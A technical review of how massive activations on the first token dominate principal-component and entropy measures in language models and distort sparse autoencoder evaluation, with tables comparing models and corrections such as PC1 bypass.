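Suppose a matrix X has one row for each token of a text, and nobody has subtracted the mean. Its squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x₀, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the direction of x₀:

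α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀ and the sum leaves out the first token. The theorem is that the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The bound holds because the largest squared singular value is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v, so any unit vector gives a lower bound. With v = x₀/‖x₀‖, each entry of Xv is ‖xᵢ‖ cos θᵢ, the component of token i's vector along x₀. For the first token, this is ‖x₀‖. The squared entries sum to M + αR.

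For example, suppose a text has 128 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 100 while each of the others has length 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 127. Even if α is zero, one direction accounts for at least 10,000/10,127 of the total squared length, or 98.7%.

This is true wherever the other 127 vectors point. The table shows the case where all 128 vectors are mutually orthogonal, so the tokens are as varied as possible.

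| Measure, without centring | All tokens the same length | First token 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 128 | 128 |
| Share of the top direction | 0.8% | 98.7% |
| Entropy of the squared singular values | 7 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Effective rank from squared singular values | 128 | 1.14 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 128 | 30 |

The bound depends on the ratio of M to R, so the first token's vector doesn't have to grow. In Gemma 7B, all the token vectors start out long, the early layers shrink every one except the first, and the valley still appears.

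### What centring would change

The top direction's share is the PC1 share only when the data are centred, but for a single long token the difference is negligible. In the example, subtracting the mean lowers the squared length along the first token's direction from 10,000 to about 9,922, and the top share is still 98.7%.

Centring matters much more when all the tokens share a large component. Suppose each of the 128 vectors is the sum of one shared vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, with the shared vector and all the individual parts at right angles to one another. The top direction then has 90% of the squared length before centring and less than 1% of the variance afterwards. Low entropy in uncentred data could therefore come from one token with a long vector or from a large shared component.

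### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy and token norms in six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Changes in the first token's norm from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In LLaMA3 8B and Pythia 410M, they also compared the measured entropy with the upper limit that the theorem implies. The two were almost equal in the middle layers, even when the researchers left α out of the limit. Without α, the limit depends only on the token norms and the number of dimensions available, so the entropy in those layers gives little information about the other tokens' directions.

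To test cause and effect, they removed what the first feed-forward network in LLaMA3 8B adds to the beginning-of-sequence token, leaving the attention output and all other tokens alone. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the others, and the attention sink disappeared. Entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M, they also capped the massive values, and entropy rose as they lowered the cap. In models that develop massive activations in several stages, the drop in entropy disappeared only when they blocked every stage.

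The ablation is good evidence that massive activations cause the valley, but it's hard to tell how many dimensions it restored, because the paper gives these values in bits but labels the entropy in its main plots as normalised. If 0.5 is in bits, the effective rank is only 1.4, so the layer would still be nearly one-dimensional, perhaps because of a component that all the tokens share. If 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum entropy, the effective rank is the square root of the largest possible rank, or 32 for a text of 1,024 tokens.

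### Compression or a dominated measure

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it into a prediction. Their main evidence is that in tasks such as classifying or retrieving texts, activations from 25% to 75% of the way through the model gave results 10–20% better than activations from early or late layers. But next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer.

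This fits their theory, but it doesn't show that fewer dimensions caused the better results. A classifier can succeed only if the information it needs is still there, and middle layers might suit classification for reasons unrelated to the first token. A more direct test would be to remove the massive activation and see whether performance on these tasks falls.

The evidence suggests that one token dominates the measure. If the middle layers compressed every token into a few directions, the other tokens would still look compressed without the first one, but in Llama-3.1-8B they don't. Without the extreme tokens, PC1 explained only 3% of the variance in Delisle and Tan's data, and the effective rank was 88% of the model's width in Wang and colleagues' data.

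Both of those results come from tokens pooled across many texts, whereas the entropy is computed for one text at a time. The tokens within a single text could still become somewhat more alike in the middle layers. But an entropy that includes the first token can't show this, because that token alone brings it close to zero.

### How a token acquires a massive activation

Mao and colleagues traced massive activations to a single coordinate. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, to rule out any effect of meaning, and left out the beginning-of-sequence token. The first token still developed massive activations in the feed-forward network of the second block. The first token's input to this network was 8.8 in coordinate 894 and below 2 in magnitude in every other coordinate. In one example, the other four tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in that coordinate.

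The network computes

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where h is the input after normalisation. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. In words, the network computes two lists of 8,192 numbers from h, passes one of them through SiLU, multiplies the lists entry by entry and uses the products as weights on the columns of W_down.

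If coordinate i of h has a large positive value x, the entries of both lists grow in proportion to x, so the products grow in proportion to x². SiLU suppresses every entry for which the gate weight on coordinate i is negative. The output is then approximately

y ≈ x² Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ,

where wⱼ is column j of W_down scaled to length 1, and the coefficients cⱼ depend only on the trained weights. For coordinate 894, a single column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients. That column already has the shape of a massive activation, with very large values in a few coordinates. The squaring also helps explain how an input of 8.8 can lead to outputs of around 400.

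Mao and colleagues then tested whether the position of the large value matters, or only its size. Moving the largest value of a random input vector into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They found a similar coordinate in five other models with up to 32 billion parameters, always in the second, third or fifth block. Its position differed between models, and in three of the six models a large negative value triggered the massive activations. In the models other than LLaMA-3.2-1B, two or three columns of W_down together produced them.

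An earlier paper, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), also derives a quadratic formula but assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged on these tokens. Mao and colleagues found this to be approximately true in only one of their six models, LLaMA-2-7B.

One of their experiments is harder to reconcile with control by a single coordinate. They overwrote the first token's value in coordinate 894 in ten ordinary sentences and measured the attention it received in the next block, which was normally 89%. At values of −7.5 or lower, the attention fell to about 46% and the massive activations disappeared. But it stayed near 89% at every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero. Other tokens have values near zero in this coordinate without becoming sinks. Either the first token's other coordinates help to trigger the massive activation, or the sink can persist with a much smaller one.

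The location of the trigger also affects how to interpret the ablation in LLaMA3 8B. Mao and colleagues found the responsible network in the second block of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened in the first block. Both results could be right if the first block supplies the value that triggers the second. The ablation would then have removed the trigger, along with anything else the first network adds to that token. Neither account explains why training gives this role to one particular coordinate.

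### Dropping the first token

Delisle and Tan tested whether leaving the first token out of the analysis fixes the problem, recomputing PC1 of the middle-layer activations after each exclusion. The table shows PC1's share of the variance for texts of up to 128 tokens. The beginning marker is the beginning-of-sequence token.

| Model | All tokens | First position excluded | Special tokens also excluded |
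|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no beginning marker | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

The remedy works well for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B with its default settings. It barely changes the result for the two Pythia models or Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations must also occur at later positions. The pattern was much the same with texts of up to 512 tokens.

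The two Llama rows come from the same model. With a beginning marker, the massive activations fall almost entirely on the marker, so excluding it removes them. Without one, other tokens apparently carry them, and excluding the first position still leaves PC1 with 91% of the variance. An analyst who changed only this tokeniser setting could reach the opposite conclusion about how many dimensions the model uses.

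In Gemma-2-2B, the start-of-text marker causes PC1's high share of the variance, since PC1 explains only 9% when the tokeniser doesn't add the marker. Excluding the first position still left PC1 with 67%, probably because padding at the start of shorter texts had pushed the marker to a later position.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, excluding the first position lowered PC1's share of the variance only from 99.9% to 99.7%, but PC1's variance fell substantially relative to the other directions. It was about 770 times the variance of all the other directions combined before the exclusion, and about 310 times afterwards. If the variance in the other directions stayed roughly the same, the exclusion removed around 60% of the variance along PC1, and the remaining 40% still dominated.

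Excluding tokens by norm is more reliable than excluding them by position. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B, a related model. In layer 7, all three removed the same 0.8% of tokens and lowered PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. This suggests a clear gap between ordinary and extreme norms in that layer. In layer 30, the two lower cut-offs reduced the share from 75% to about 8%, but the highest removed almost no tokens and left it at 75%. A cut-off that suits the middle layers can therefore fail near the output, where the norms become more equal.

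The filter also has to remove nearly all the extreme tokens. When PC1 has 99.7% of the variance, missing just one in forty of these tokens would still leave PC1 with about 90%.

### Clipping the most variable coordinates

Another option is to keep every token and limit the extreme coordinates. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* used this approach to check its measures, effective rank and the participation ratio, in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers took 2,048 token vectors from 100 prompts, clipped the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations, and recomputed both measures.

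The order of the eight models didn't change on either measure, and neither did one of the paper's main findings, the link between low participation ratios and success at completing symbol patterns. This is evidence that a few extreme coordinates don't determine the ranking, but it comes from the last layer, which the paper uses by default and where the top coordinate accounts for only about 9% of the variance on average.

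In the middle layers of all eight models, both measures fell to their lowest possible value, which means that almost all the variance lay in one direction. The calculations already subtract the mean, so centring doesn't remove this drop. The paper describes the middle layers as distilling the input into compact signals, but a few tokens with massive activations would produce the same drop.

Clipping at three standard deviations probably wouldn't stop the extreme values from dominating PC1, because they inflate the standard deviation. Suppose one token in every hundred has a value of 2,500 in one of 4,096 coordinates, and all the other values are Gaussian with a median magnitude of 0.2. The standard deviation of the extreme coordinate is about 249, so clipping lowers the value of 2,500 only to about 770. The coordinate loses around 90% of its variance, but PC1's share of the total variance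 falls only from about 99% to 94%. A limit based on the median would work much better, because the extreme values hardly affect the median.

### Controls on a measure of depth

Massive activations can also distort comparisons between layers. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured how much a model's activations change from layer to layer, then checked whether extreme tokens explained the results. For each of 10,000 passages, they averaged the token vectors at each layer. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two layers arrange the passages similarly, regardless of rotation or overall scale.

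If ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers that are k steps apart in a model with L layers, the effective depth is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

with k running from 1 to L − 1. It equals L if the layers are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all alike.

A low value is normal, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If every layer's addition has the same covariance and is uncorrelated with the others, layer j contains everything in an earlier layer i plus j − i further additions. The CKA between them is then i/j. Substituting this into the formula gives D = 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 however many layers the model has. An effective depth near 1 therefore doesn't mean that a model wastes most of its layers.

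Gahtan and colleagues report that fifteen of their sixteen models were 21–44% below this reference value, so these models' layers were more alike than uncorrelated additions would make them. The other model, Gemma-3-12B, was 17% above it.

They then repeated the measurement with several controls. One used only the second token of each passage, another rescaled every token vector to length 1 before averaging, and others removed the leading principal components from each layer. The table shows some of the results. A positive percentage means that the model is below the reference value. The norm ratio is the first token's norm divided by that of the other tokens, taken from the layer where this ratio is largest.

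| Model | Norm ratio | Original | Second token only | Tokens rescaled | PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | −17.0% | +41.6% | +34.4% | +31.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | +23.9% | +41.0% | +41.3% | +38.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | +41.2% | +34.5% | +41.1% | +36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | +40.9% | +16.4% | +44.3% | +39.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 10 | +28.3% | −6.5% | +30.1% | +20.0% |

The result for Gemma-3-12B changed sign under every control, so the original result was an artefact of a few extreme values. The general pattern held, with all sixteen models below the reference value after rescaling the tokens or removing PC1, and fifteen below it when only the second token counted. These controls are a stronger check than the clipping test because they include the layers where massive activations occur.

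Rescaling appears to be the least disruptive control. It changed the result by only 0.1 percentage points in OLMo-2-7B, whose first-token activation is hardly longer than the rest. Using the second token is much cruder, since its activation can reflect at most the first two tokens of a passage. This may be why the figure for Qwen3.5-9B fell so far, and why the figure for Pythia-70M, the smallest model, crossed the reference value in the other direction. Removing PC1 lowered the figure for OLMo-2-7B by about 5 points, so it probably also removes some ordinary similarity between layers.

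The size of the first token's norm doesn't predict how much the token distorts the measure. Llama-3.1-8B has a far more extreme first token than Gemma-3-12B, but its result moved by 17 points, while Gemma's moved by more than 50. Training seems to be part of the explanation for Gemma, because a randomly initialised Gemma-3-4B was 44% below the reference value and the trained version was 2% below. Gemma-3-27B was originally 8% above the reference value. Removing PC1 brought it to 3% below, and removing the top three components brought it to 28% below. The conclusion that this model's layers are unusually similar depends heavily on how many components the analyst removes.

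## How one component misleads the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by two metrics. Variance explained measures how closely its output matches the activations, and ablation damage measures how much worse the model predicts text when one latent is removed. A dominant PC1 distorts both. Delisle and Tan found that an SAE could explain 99.96% of the variance while missing a third of the content variance. They also found that the latents with the highest ablation damage were often the least likely to reappear in a second training run.

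### How many latents recur between training runs

A number called the seed sets an SAE's random starting weights. If SAEs found the features a model uses, the choice of seed shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs trained with different seeds to maximize average cosine similarity. They paired them once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

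When SAEs with 131,000 latents were trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents recurred across runs. For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, 42% recurred, and about 35% appeared in only one of nine runs. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the share that recurred, while longer training raised it. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model could predict when it was active with 86.5% accuracy, although its cosine similarity to its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activations, but that its latents aren't a complete list of the model's features.

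Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Latents that almost never recurred contributed little, since removing them did much less harm than removing a quarter as many stable ones. These unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they spanned similar subspaces. In a synthetic example of how this can happen, 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, and SAEs divided the plane differently each time. Latents for those 20 features recurred in about 25% of runs, while latents for the other 80 nearly always recurred.

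*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched latents had an average cosine of about 0.80. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it averages the cosines instead of counting those above a threshold, and because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

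They also adapt a uniqueness theorem. Two SAEs that reconstruct the same data exactly, with k active latents per token, must have the same directions, apart from order and scale, if two main conditions hold: different combinations of k latents never produce the same output, and the data contain enough different combinations. Massive activations fit the second condition badly because they repeatedly supply nearly the same vector.

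### The most important latents recur least

Delisle and Tan trained their TopK SAEs (k = 64) on the middle layers of ten models, usually with five seeds per model and five million tokens of Wikipedia text. To measure a latent's importance, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, set that latent to zero and recorded the increase in loss. Their test of recurrence requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. It is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's test because it ignores the encoder.

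One might expect important latents to recur more often than others, since the model and its data should do more to determine their directions. The table shows how often latents recurred, along with PC1 shares computed on held-out text.

| Model | PC1 share | All latents | Top 50 | Top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 60.1% |
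| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 71.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 63.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 84.4% |

In Qwen, GPT-2 and the three larger Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents failed to recur, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-70B, where 38% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 56% of all latents. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, the most important latents recurred more often than latents overall.

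The inversion affects only the very top of the ranking. The top 300 latents recurred more often than average in all nine models in the table, and importance had a weak positive correlation with recurrence across whole dictionaries. But researchers use the very top of the ranking to pick latents to study, for example when tracing how a model carries out a task.

This also helps reconcile the inversion with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents matter little, since they sampled latents at random instead of taking the most important ones. Their data may also have differed. Their GPT-2 SAEs explained about 89% of the variance, compared with 99.6% for Delisle and Tan's, which suggests that massive activations contributed much less of the variance.

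It's less clear why the Llama models are only partly affected. Delisle and Tan attribute this to the beginning-of-sequence token, which carries nearly all of Llama's massive activations. But GPT-2's massive activations are also confined to the first position, and its inversion is severe. When Delisle and Tan ignored the loss at the first position while ranking GPT-2's latents, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70%. This suggests that most of the damage is to the prediction the model makes from the first token. Llama may have less information to lose there because its first token is always the same marker, while GPT-2's is a real word.

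The Gemma exception also depends on how importance is measured. Recurrence among the top 50 in Gemma-2-9B was 16% instead of 92% with a gradient-based score, which estimates each latent's effect without removing it.

### How several latents can share one component

Suppose PC1 runs along the horizontal axis, all content lies along the vertical axis, and a massive activation is (12, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 12 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 10:

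10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (12, 0).

The horizontal parts add up and the vertical parts cancel. Delisle and Tan call partly aligned latents like these tiles.

TopK training limits how many latents are active, but not how large their activations are. Both solutions have zero error and fit within a budget of 64, so the training objective doesn't favor either one. With a third dimension, another run could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. The cosine between a tile from the first run and a tile from the second is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so neither recurs, although both runs reconstruct the same vector. Delisle and Tan prove that an isolated PC1 component has infinitely many exact solutions of this kind, including pairs of solutions whose tiles are almost at right angles to each other.

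Removing one of the two tiles leaves (6, 8), which has half the original PC1 component and an error of 8 in a direction where the original activation was zero. Removing both tiles leaves (0, 0), which has no error in that direction.

In real SAEs, dozens of latents together reconstruct the PC1 component of a massive activation. PC1 alignment is the squared cosine between a latent's direction and PC1. On massive-activation tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had an alignment of at least 0.01. Suppose 63 latents, each with an alignment of 0.05, contribute equally to a massive activation 40 times as long as an ordinary one. Removing one latent would then lose only 1/63 of the PC1 component, but it would create an error outside PC1 nearly three times as long as an ordinary activation.

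Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the usual rate. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and at most 2.6% of them recurred. The tiles accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation damage. Five of the ten dictionaries had one or two latents with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these recurred in every run. Their recurrence is partly arithmetic, because two latents with an alignment of 0.7 have a cosine of 0.7 even if their other parts are unrelated.

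The proof covers only an isolated component, and real activations also contain content. An SAE that uses 63 latents for PC1 has one left for everything else on that token, so a single aligned latent should be better. Training may get stuck before finding that solution. When Delisle and Tan initialized one GPT-2 latent along PC1, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1, and recurrence among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. But the unexplained share of content variance also rose, from 14.9% to 16.5%. These SAEs had about a quarter fewer live latents, which may be why they did worse.

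Another experiment gives little support to the idea that many solutions are equally good in practice. Across eight models, Delisle and Tan restarted the PC1-aligned latents from random directions 40 times and trained only those latents. None of the restarts came within 1% of the original reconstruction error. It was hard for the restarts to match that error, though, because the rest of each dictionary had already adapted to the original latents.

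### Removing the two parts separately

If tiles do damage by breaking a cancellation, the damage should come from the part of each latent outside PC1. To test this, Delisle and Tan split each top-50 latent's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and removed them separately. In GPT-2, removing only the part outside PC1 reproduced 97.5% of the damage from removing whole latents. The figure was 88% to 100% in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and lower in Pythia-6.9B (78%) and Llama-3.1-8B (71%).

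These results show that losing PC1 isn't the main source of the damage, but they don't prove that cancellation is involved. A latent with an alignment of 0.05 has 95% of its squared length outside PC1, so removing that part removes most of the latent. The Gemma models gave similar results, but without the inversion.

Removing all 50 latents together is more revealing. The table shows the increase in Qwen-2.5-7B's loss, in nats per prediction.

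| What was removed | Whole latents | Parts along PC1 | Parts outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All 50 latents together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

Nearly all the damage comes from outside PC1 when the latents are removed one at a time, but when they are removed together, losing PC1 does more than twice as much damage as losing the rest. The two-tile example shows the same pattern, since removing both tiles leaves no error outside PC1. The rows aren't strictly comparable because effects on the loss aren't additive, but the reversal is large.

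Delisle and Tan also measured cancellation directly. They added up the squared lengths of the latents' parts outside PC1 and divided the total by the squared length of the parts' vector sum. Without cancellation, this ratio is about 1, as it was for random sets of latents. For the PC1-aligned latents, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Recurrence also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing each active latent's value with another of its own positive values, instead of zero, gave 83% recurrence among GPT-2's top 50. If a tile has nearly the same activation on every massive-activation token, swapping one value for another would hardly disturb the cancellation. In Pythia-1.4B, however, recurrence was still only 27.5%.

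### How variance explained hides the error

The effect of PC1 on variance explained follows from a short calculation. Let w be the PC1 share, and let E be the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so

E(total) = w × E(PC1) + (1 − w) × E(content).

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

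E(content) / E(total) ≈ 1/(1 − w),

which they call the dominance factor. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models they measured, five of which appear below.

| Model | PC1 share | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
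| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The factor is very sensitive to rounding when w is close to 1. For Qwen, a PC1 share of 99.9% gives a factor of 1,000, while 99.888% gives 893. Likewise, 99.96% of variance explained leaves 0.04% unexplained, and dividing 33% by 0.04% gives 825 instead of 891.5.

The dominance factor makes comparisons between models unreliable. Among the SAEs for the nine models, Qwen's had the best total score but the worst content score. Comparisons between SAEs trained on the same activations are more reliable, because the factor is the same for all of them as long as each reconstructs PC1 well.

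Massive activations can still affect the content score after PC1 is set aside. In Qwen, tokens with very large norms made up 1.9% of the sample but contributed about a quarter of the content error. The SAE's content error of 33% is still lower than the 47% left by the best 64 principal components outside PC1, chosen separately for each token.

### A penalty on activation size

If tiling persists because TopK doesn't penalize large activations, adding a penalty should reduce it. In the two-dimensional example, the aligned latent has an activation of 12, while the activations of the two tiles add up to 20. In general, latents with directions of length 1 need a total activation at least as large as the length of the vector they reconstruct. They reach that minimum only if every active latent points exactly along the vector.

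Delisle and Tan therefore added β times the sum of the activations to the TopK loss and trained five GPT-2 SAEs at each value of β.

| β | Recurrence among the top 50 | Average active latents | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 13.87% |

This is strong evidence that the freedom to choose activation sizes causes the inversion, since almost nothing else changed. But contrary to what the simple example suggests, the penalty didn't replace the tiles with one aligned latent. The number of latents with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred, up from 3%. The runs also agreed much better outside PC1, where the average cosine between matched top-50 latents rose from 0.17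 to 0.83. The penalty apparently led every run to divide the activations in a similar way.

A similar penalty worked in Pythia-1.4B, where β = 0.1 raised recurrence from 10% to 94%. But the right strength is hard to know in advance. At β = 10, only about 8 latents per token stayed active and more than half of the content variance was unexplained. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, β = 0.3 left almost no latents active.

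### Which SAE designs show the inversion

Other SAE designs control activity differently. BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of tokens instead of to each token, and JumpReLU keeps every latent whose score exceeds a threshold. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how large its activation is. The older ReLU design has no fixed limit and penalises the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). The table shows recurrence among the top 50 latents. For this comparison, Delisle and Tan ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest average squared activation, so some TopK figures differ from the earlier ones.

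| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10% | 18% | 26% | 15% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

Only the ReLU design, which directly penalises activation size, had high recurrence in every model. The Gated results were erratic. For example, raising the sparsity penalty from 7 to 8 in Pythia-6.9B increased recurrence from 15% to 77%.

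Gated SAEs also allow a more precise test of the cause, because their usual penalty acts on whether a latent activates and doesn't affect the parameters that only set how strongly it activates. Adding a penalty of 0.3 on activation size in GPT-2 raised recurrence from 11% to 98%. Delisle and Tan then used a penalty of 0.1 and restricted which parameters it could change. Recurrence was 89% when the penalty changed only the parameters that set activation size, and 10% when it changed only the shared encoder.

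Studies of whole dictionaries disagree about which design is more stable, but Paulo and Belrose found that latents recurred more in ReLU SAEs than in TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that under 1% of ReLU latents almost never recurred, compared with 5% to 12% of TopK latents. However, their more stable ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance, 83% with about 62 active latents, while TopK explained 89% with 64.

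Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, with TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent. The difference may come from which latents each study counts. Song and colleagues average over all latents, and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active ones that matched poorly. Delisle and Tan count only latents that are active on at least about one token in a thousand.

### How far the results extend

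Delisle and Tan used texts of at most 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common and probably exaggerates PC1's effect. For a publicly released SAE trained on Pythia-160M, content error was 8.1 times total error with 128-token contexts, 3.0 times with 512 and 1.5 times with 2,049. They trained all their language-model SAEs on one collection of Wikipedia articles, so the results may differ for code, conversation or other languages.

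The dictionaries were also small, with 3,072 latents for GPT-2 and 32,768 for the largest model. Doubling the width for GPT-2 left the median number of tiles almost unchanged, at 64, but much larger dictionaries could behave differently. Training was also short. The five million activations were each reused about 16 times, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main SAEs on a billion activations.

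Tiling explains little of the overall difference between runs, because tiles are only about 1% of live latents. Removing PC1 from the training data made most of the top 50 latents recur, but the recurrence rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. Longer training would probably raise that rate, but not to 100%. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of latents that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

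## Corrections for sparse autoencoders compared

The penalty on activation size made important latents recur, but PC1 remains in the data and still hides most of the content error. Other corrections remove PC1 before training, ignore the latents that carry it, or rescale the activations so that it no longer dominates.

| Correction | What it changes | What it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
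| PC1 bypass | Takes PC1 out of the SAE's input | The model still receives PC1 | Retraining, and the SAE no longer describes PC1 |
| Post-hoc exclusion | Leaves PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking | The SAE and its output | Content error stays as it was |
| One latent started along PC1 | The starting weights | The data and the training objective | Fewer live latents, higher content error |
| Per-token normalisation | Gives every token vector the same length | Each vector's direction | Large errors on long tokens |
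| Norm filtering | Drops extreme tokens from training | Ordinary tokens | The SAE fails on extreme tokens |
| Whitening | Gives every component similar variance | All components | Amplified noise, higher total error |
| Removing more components | Takes several leading components out of the input | The model still receives them | May remove content |
| Pooling latents across runs | Keeps the latents that recur most often | Most of the explained variance | Training several SAEs |

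### How PC1 bypass works

Delisle and Tan train the SAE on activations without PC1 and put PC1 back before the model continues:

1. Compute the mean activation μ over the training data and subtract it.
2. Estimate PC1, a direction v of length 1, from the covariance of 50,000 centred activations.
3. For each activation x, compute its coefficient along PC1, c = vᵀ(x − μ), and subtract cv.
4. Train the SAE on what remains.
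5. Add cv and μ to the SAE's output and pass the result to the model.

The full reconstruction is

x̂ = μ + cv + SAE(x − μ − cv).

The model still receives the large values that its attention sinks depend on, but the SAE doesn't have to rebuild them from partly aligned latents. In exchange, the method stores one extra number per token.

The table shows recurrence among the 50 most important latents. The last two columns show how much bypass reduced the content error and the extra model loss caused by using the SAE's output instead of the real activations.

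| Model | Standard | Bypass | Content error | Extra model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | −2.2% | −8.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | −1.6% | −10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 95.5% | −1.9% | −10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | −4.9% | −3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | −33.9% | −43.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | −0.8% | −2.8% |

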